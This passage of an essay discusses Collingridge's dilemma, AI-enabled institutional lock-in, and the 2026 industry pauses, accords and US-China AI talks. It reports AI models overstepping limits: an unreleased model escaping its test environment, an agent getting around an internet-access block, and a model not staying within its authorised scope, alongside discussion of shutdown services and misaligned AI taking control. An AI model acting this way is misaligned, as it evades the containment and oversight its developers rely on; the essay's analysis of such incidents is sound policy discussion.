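| 6 | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| 10 | 50 | 20 | −30 |

Going back is financially worthwhile for the office only before year four. After that, the office will keep software it would never have bought had it known about the harm. A large enough harm would still justify going back, but the harm required rises each year, and by year ten it would have to exceed 15 a year. If customers suffer half of the original harm, the office loses only 6 a year, which is less than it saves, so it never has a financial reason to go back.

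The office could keep a few people in practice at the task. Suppose this costs 1 a year and keeps the cost of taking the task back at 5 or less. If the harm comes to light after six years, the office will have spent 6 on practice and can gain 15 by taking the task back, leaving it 9 better off. If there is no harm, it has wasted 6. The practice is worth paying for only if the chance of such a harm is above 40 per cent (6/15). A rival that does without it has lower costs every year until something goes wrong.

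Real costs may not rise so steadily. They could level off once everyone who knew the job has left, or fall if better software made it easier to train replacements. But the illustration shows the problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, people can easily change a technology but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people could correct cheaply if the choice proved wrong. A gradual transition makes this possible, because each step reveals some of its effects before the next one, but it also gives people longer to become dependent on the technology.

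Being able to switch a system off does not solve this problem. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI now has a central service, Control Room, that can stop any of its research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The service must authorize a model before it produces an answer, and if the service fails, the models stop. This could contain a dangerous experiment. But a hospital that had laid off its diagnosticians would need much longer to hire and train new ones, so its managers would be very reluctant to stop the model.

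### Institutions that could keep themselves unchanged

The office gets stuck because people forget and adapt, and nobody has to defend its decision. An institution could also use AI to make itself permanent on purpose. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the long-term future as locked in when people could previously not have known how it would turn out, and the range of likely outcomes then becomes much smaller. Human extinction would be one example. The paper argues that AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person would make it feasible, even without superintelligence, to build an institution that pursued the same values for millions of years.

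Past rulers had to rely on people with wishes of their own, and the rulers' values changed as they passed from one generation to the next. AI could remove both obstacles. An institution could store its founding values digitally, correct any copying errors and keep copies in many places. In an unfamiliar case, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI system, whose values had not drifted, and ask it to decide.

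It could also have several systems with slightly different histories vote on decisions. If each of three systems misjudged a case 1 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong only about three times in 10,000. But systems based on the same model tend to share mistakes, as Anthropic found when it put one agent in charge of another in its shop.

The institution would then have to stop anyone else from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues think it could if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim only that this is feasible and leave open how likely it is. They also assume that people learn to make AI systems follow the values they intend. If nobody does, they expect misaligned AI could rule instead. *Weak point in most important century*, a post by a writer whose larger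 argument uses lock-in, counts it among the weakest parts of that argument and calls the argument's main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

The idea still matters for a gradual transition, because a series of ordinary decisions could assemble most of such an institution. A government might automate its tax office to save money, its courts to reduce delays and its police to prevent crime. Once it no longer needed officials and soldiers, who might refuse an order, people outside the government might have no way left to reverse the automation. Gradual disempowerment leads to the same outcome. In the office example, by contrast, reversal only costs a little more each year.

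Some stability is desirable, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that liberal democracy may need it to survive in the long run. Constitutions already deliberately make certain changes difficult, usually by requiring more votes or more time than an ordinary law, but later generations can still amend most of them.

### The pauses and accords of 2026

Slowing AI development would give new systems longer to spread and institutions longer to settle. This became a serious proposal inside the industry in 2026, when "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies, called for preparations to slow down if necessary. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that people then debated when slowing down would be prudent and whether to prepare for it at all. He adds that many became much more alarmed after learning that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models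 had access to a shared message board.

In August, OpenAI halted some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). That pause lasted two weeks, though its largest planned training run remained on hold for longer. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around a block on internet access. This second pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

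The *Wall Street Journal* reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company kept selling other advanced models, and in December it agreed to make Astra and Sol 6.2 models available through a coding platform owned by SpaceX, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

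On 12 September, between the two pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
- Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
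- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so that companies there do not speed up while their rivals slow down.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second may need government help even if the companies are willing, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei suggested the US government could grant exemptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

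On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed legislation that would include mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

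Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. The company will no longer use a frontier model for research on more capable models for the first 14 days after training it, although safety research is exempt. He wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

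Outsiders cannot easily verify such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. The company also released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares started trading. But the blog accepts that some training run was delayed, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

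### What slowing down could gain and lose

In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He wants the time mainly for research on making models safe, but other institutions could use it too. If a new law takes two years and capability doubles every four months, the law will apply to systems 64 times as capable as those its drafters knew. If capability doubles every eight months instead, the systems will be eight times as capable.

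The pauses of 2026 lasted two weeks, 11 days and six weeks, which can be long enough to repair a company's security but not for a legislature to design a new tax. A mandatory wait between models would give more time, because it would apply to every new model. It would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, the time one round of AI improvement takes. Even if a model could design and train its successor instantly, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and Anthropic's own 14-day rule about 26.

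A rule that made laboratories wait after every new model, without limiting how much each one improves, would give them a reason to put as many improvements as possible into each model. Society would then face fewer but larger jumps. A pause in training can have the same effect if everything else continues. During Anthropic's delay, smaller experiments go on and will make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). At the recent growth rate of AI computing power, a laboratory that gave up large training runs for a year could resume them with more than three times as much computing power. The improvements delayed by the pause might then arrive within weeks.

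Slowing down can also let someone else take the lead. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory would achieve much less by pausing alone, because it would fall behind without making the others any safer. The report therefore favours a pause that takes effect only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries join it and can verify that the rest have stopped. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its next training run.

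Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, but a much smaller part of the 6 to 12 months by which American companies lead Chinese ones. American companies could therefore slow down together for a while and probably stay ahead. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), agrees that they have time for reasonable precautions. He is more critical of Anthropic's general strategy of staying among the leaders so that others copy its safety practices. He thinks this also encourages the others to race towards superintelligence, and that the practices they copy are still far from adequate.

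The case for slowing down is therefore strongest when the leading companies do it together, under rules that outsiders can check, and when governments use the extra time. By December 2026 Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators, but Amodei's speed limit was only a proposal.

### Diplomacy or the beginning of a singleton

A worldwide slowdown would need an authority that every laboratory obeyed, which raises the question of whether the talks between the United States and China are an early form of a singleton. The two countries agreed in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety. In September they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026; CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). US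 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries should use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both versions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also mentions an agreement on minimum safety rules, but gives little sign of what they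 would require.

The promise made in Shenzhen resembles earlier diplomacy between rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and remained enemies for decades. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen promise covers more weapons but is harder to check, since an inspector who looks at a drone can't tell whether a person will choose its targets. Rivals normally talk partly to learn about each other. Former American officials support the US-China talks partly because they could reveal China's advances and weaknesses, according to Chow in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026).

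A singleton has to be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy, and nothing agreed in 2026 provides even a small part of that ability. Neither the United States nor China can inspect the other's laboratories or stop a training run there, and the United States still restricts sales of advanced chips to China. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi has offered developing countries an alternative to Western AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. The cooperation may also depend on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

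Amodei's proposed agency would come closer, because it could make a laboratory wait and might be able to ban a dangerous model. Within one country, though, it would be ordinary regulation, much like the approval of new medicines. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei has plans for aligning AI but not the officials who would control it. This is a fair worry about any powerful regulator, and it would be far more serious for a global one, because nobody could escape its mistakes by moving.

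In 2026, a few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. Enforcing such a limit would require an authority of that kind, because the limit would fail as soon as one laboratory anywhere exceeded it. The authority would have to inspect every large data centre in the world, including military ones, and be able to shut any of them down.
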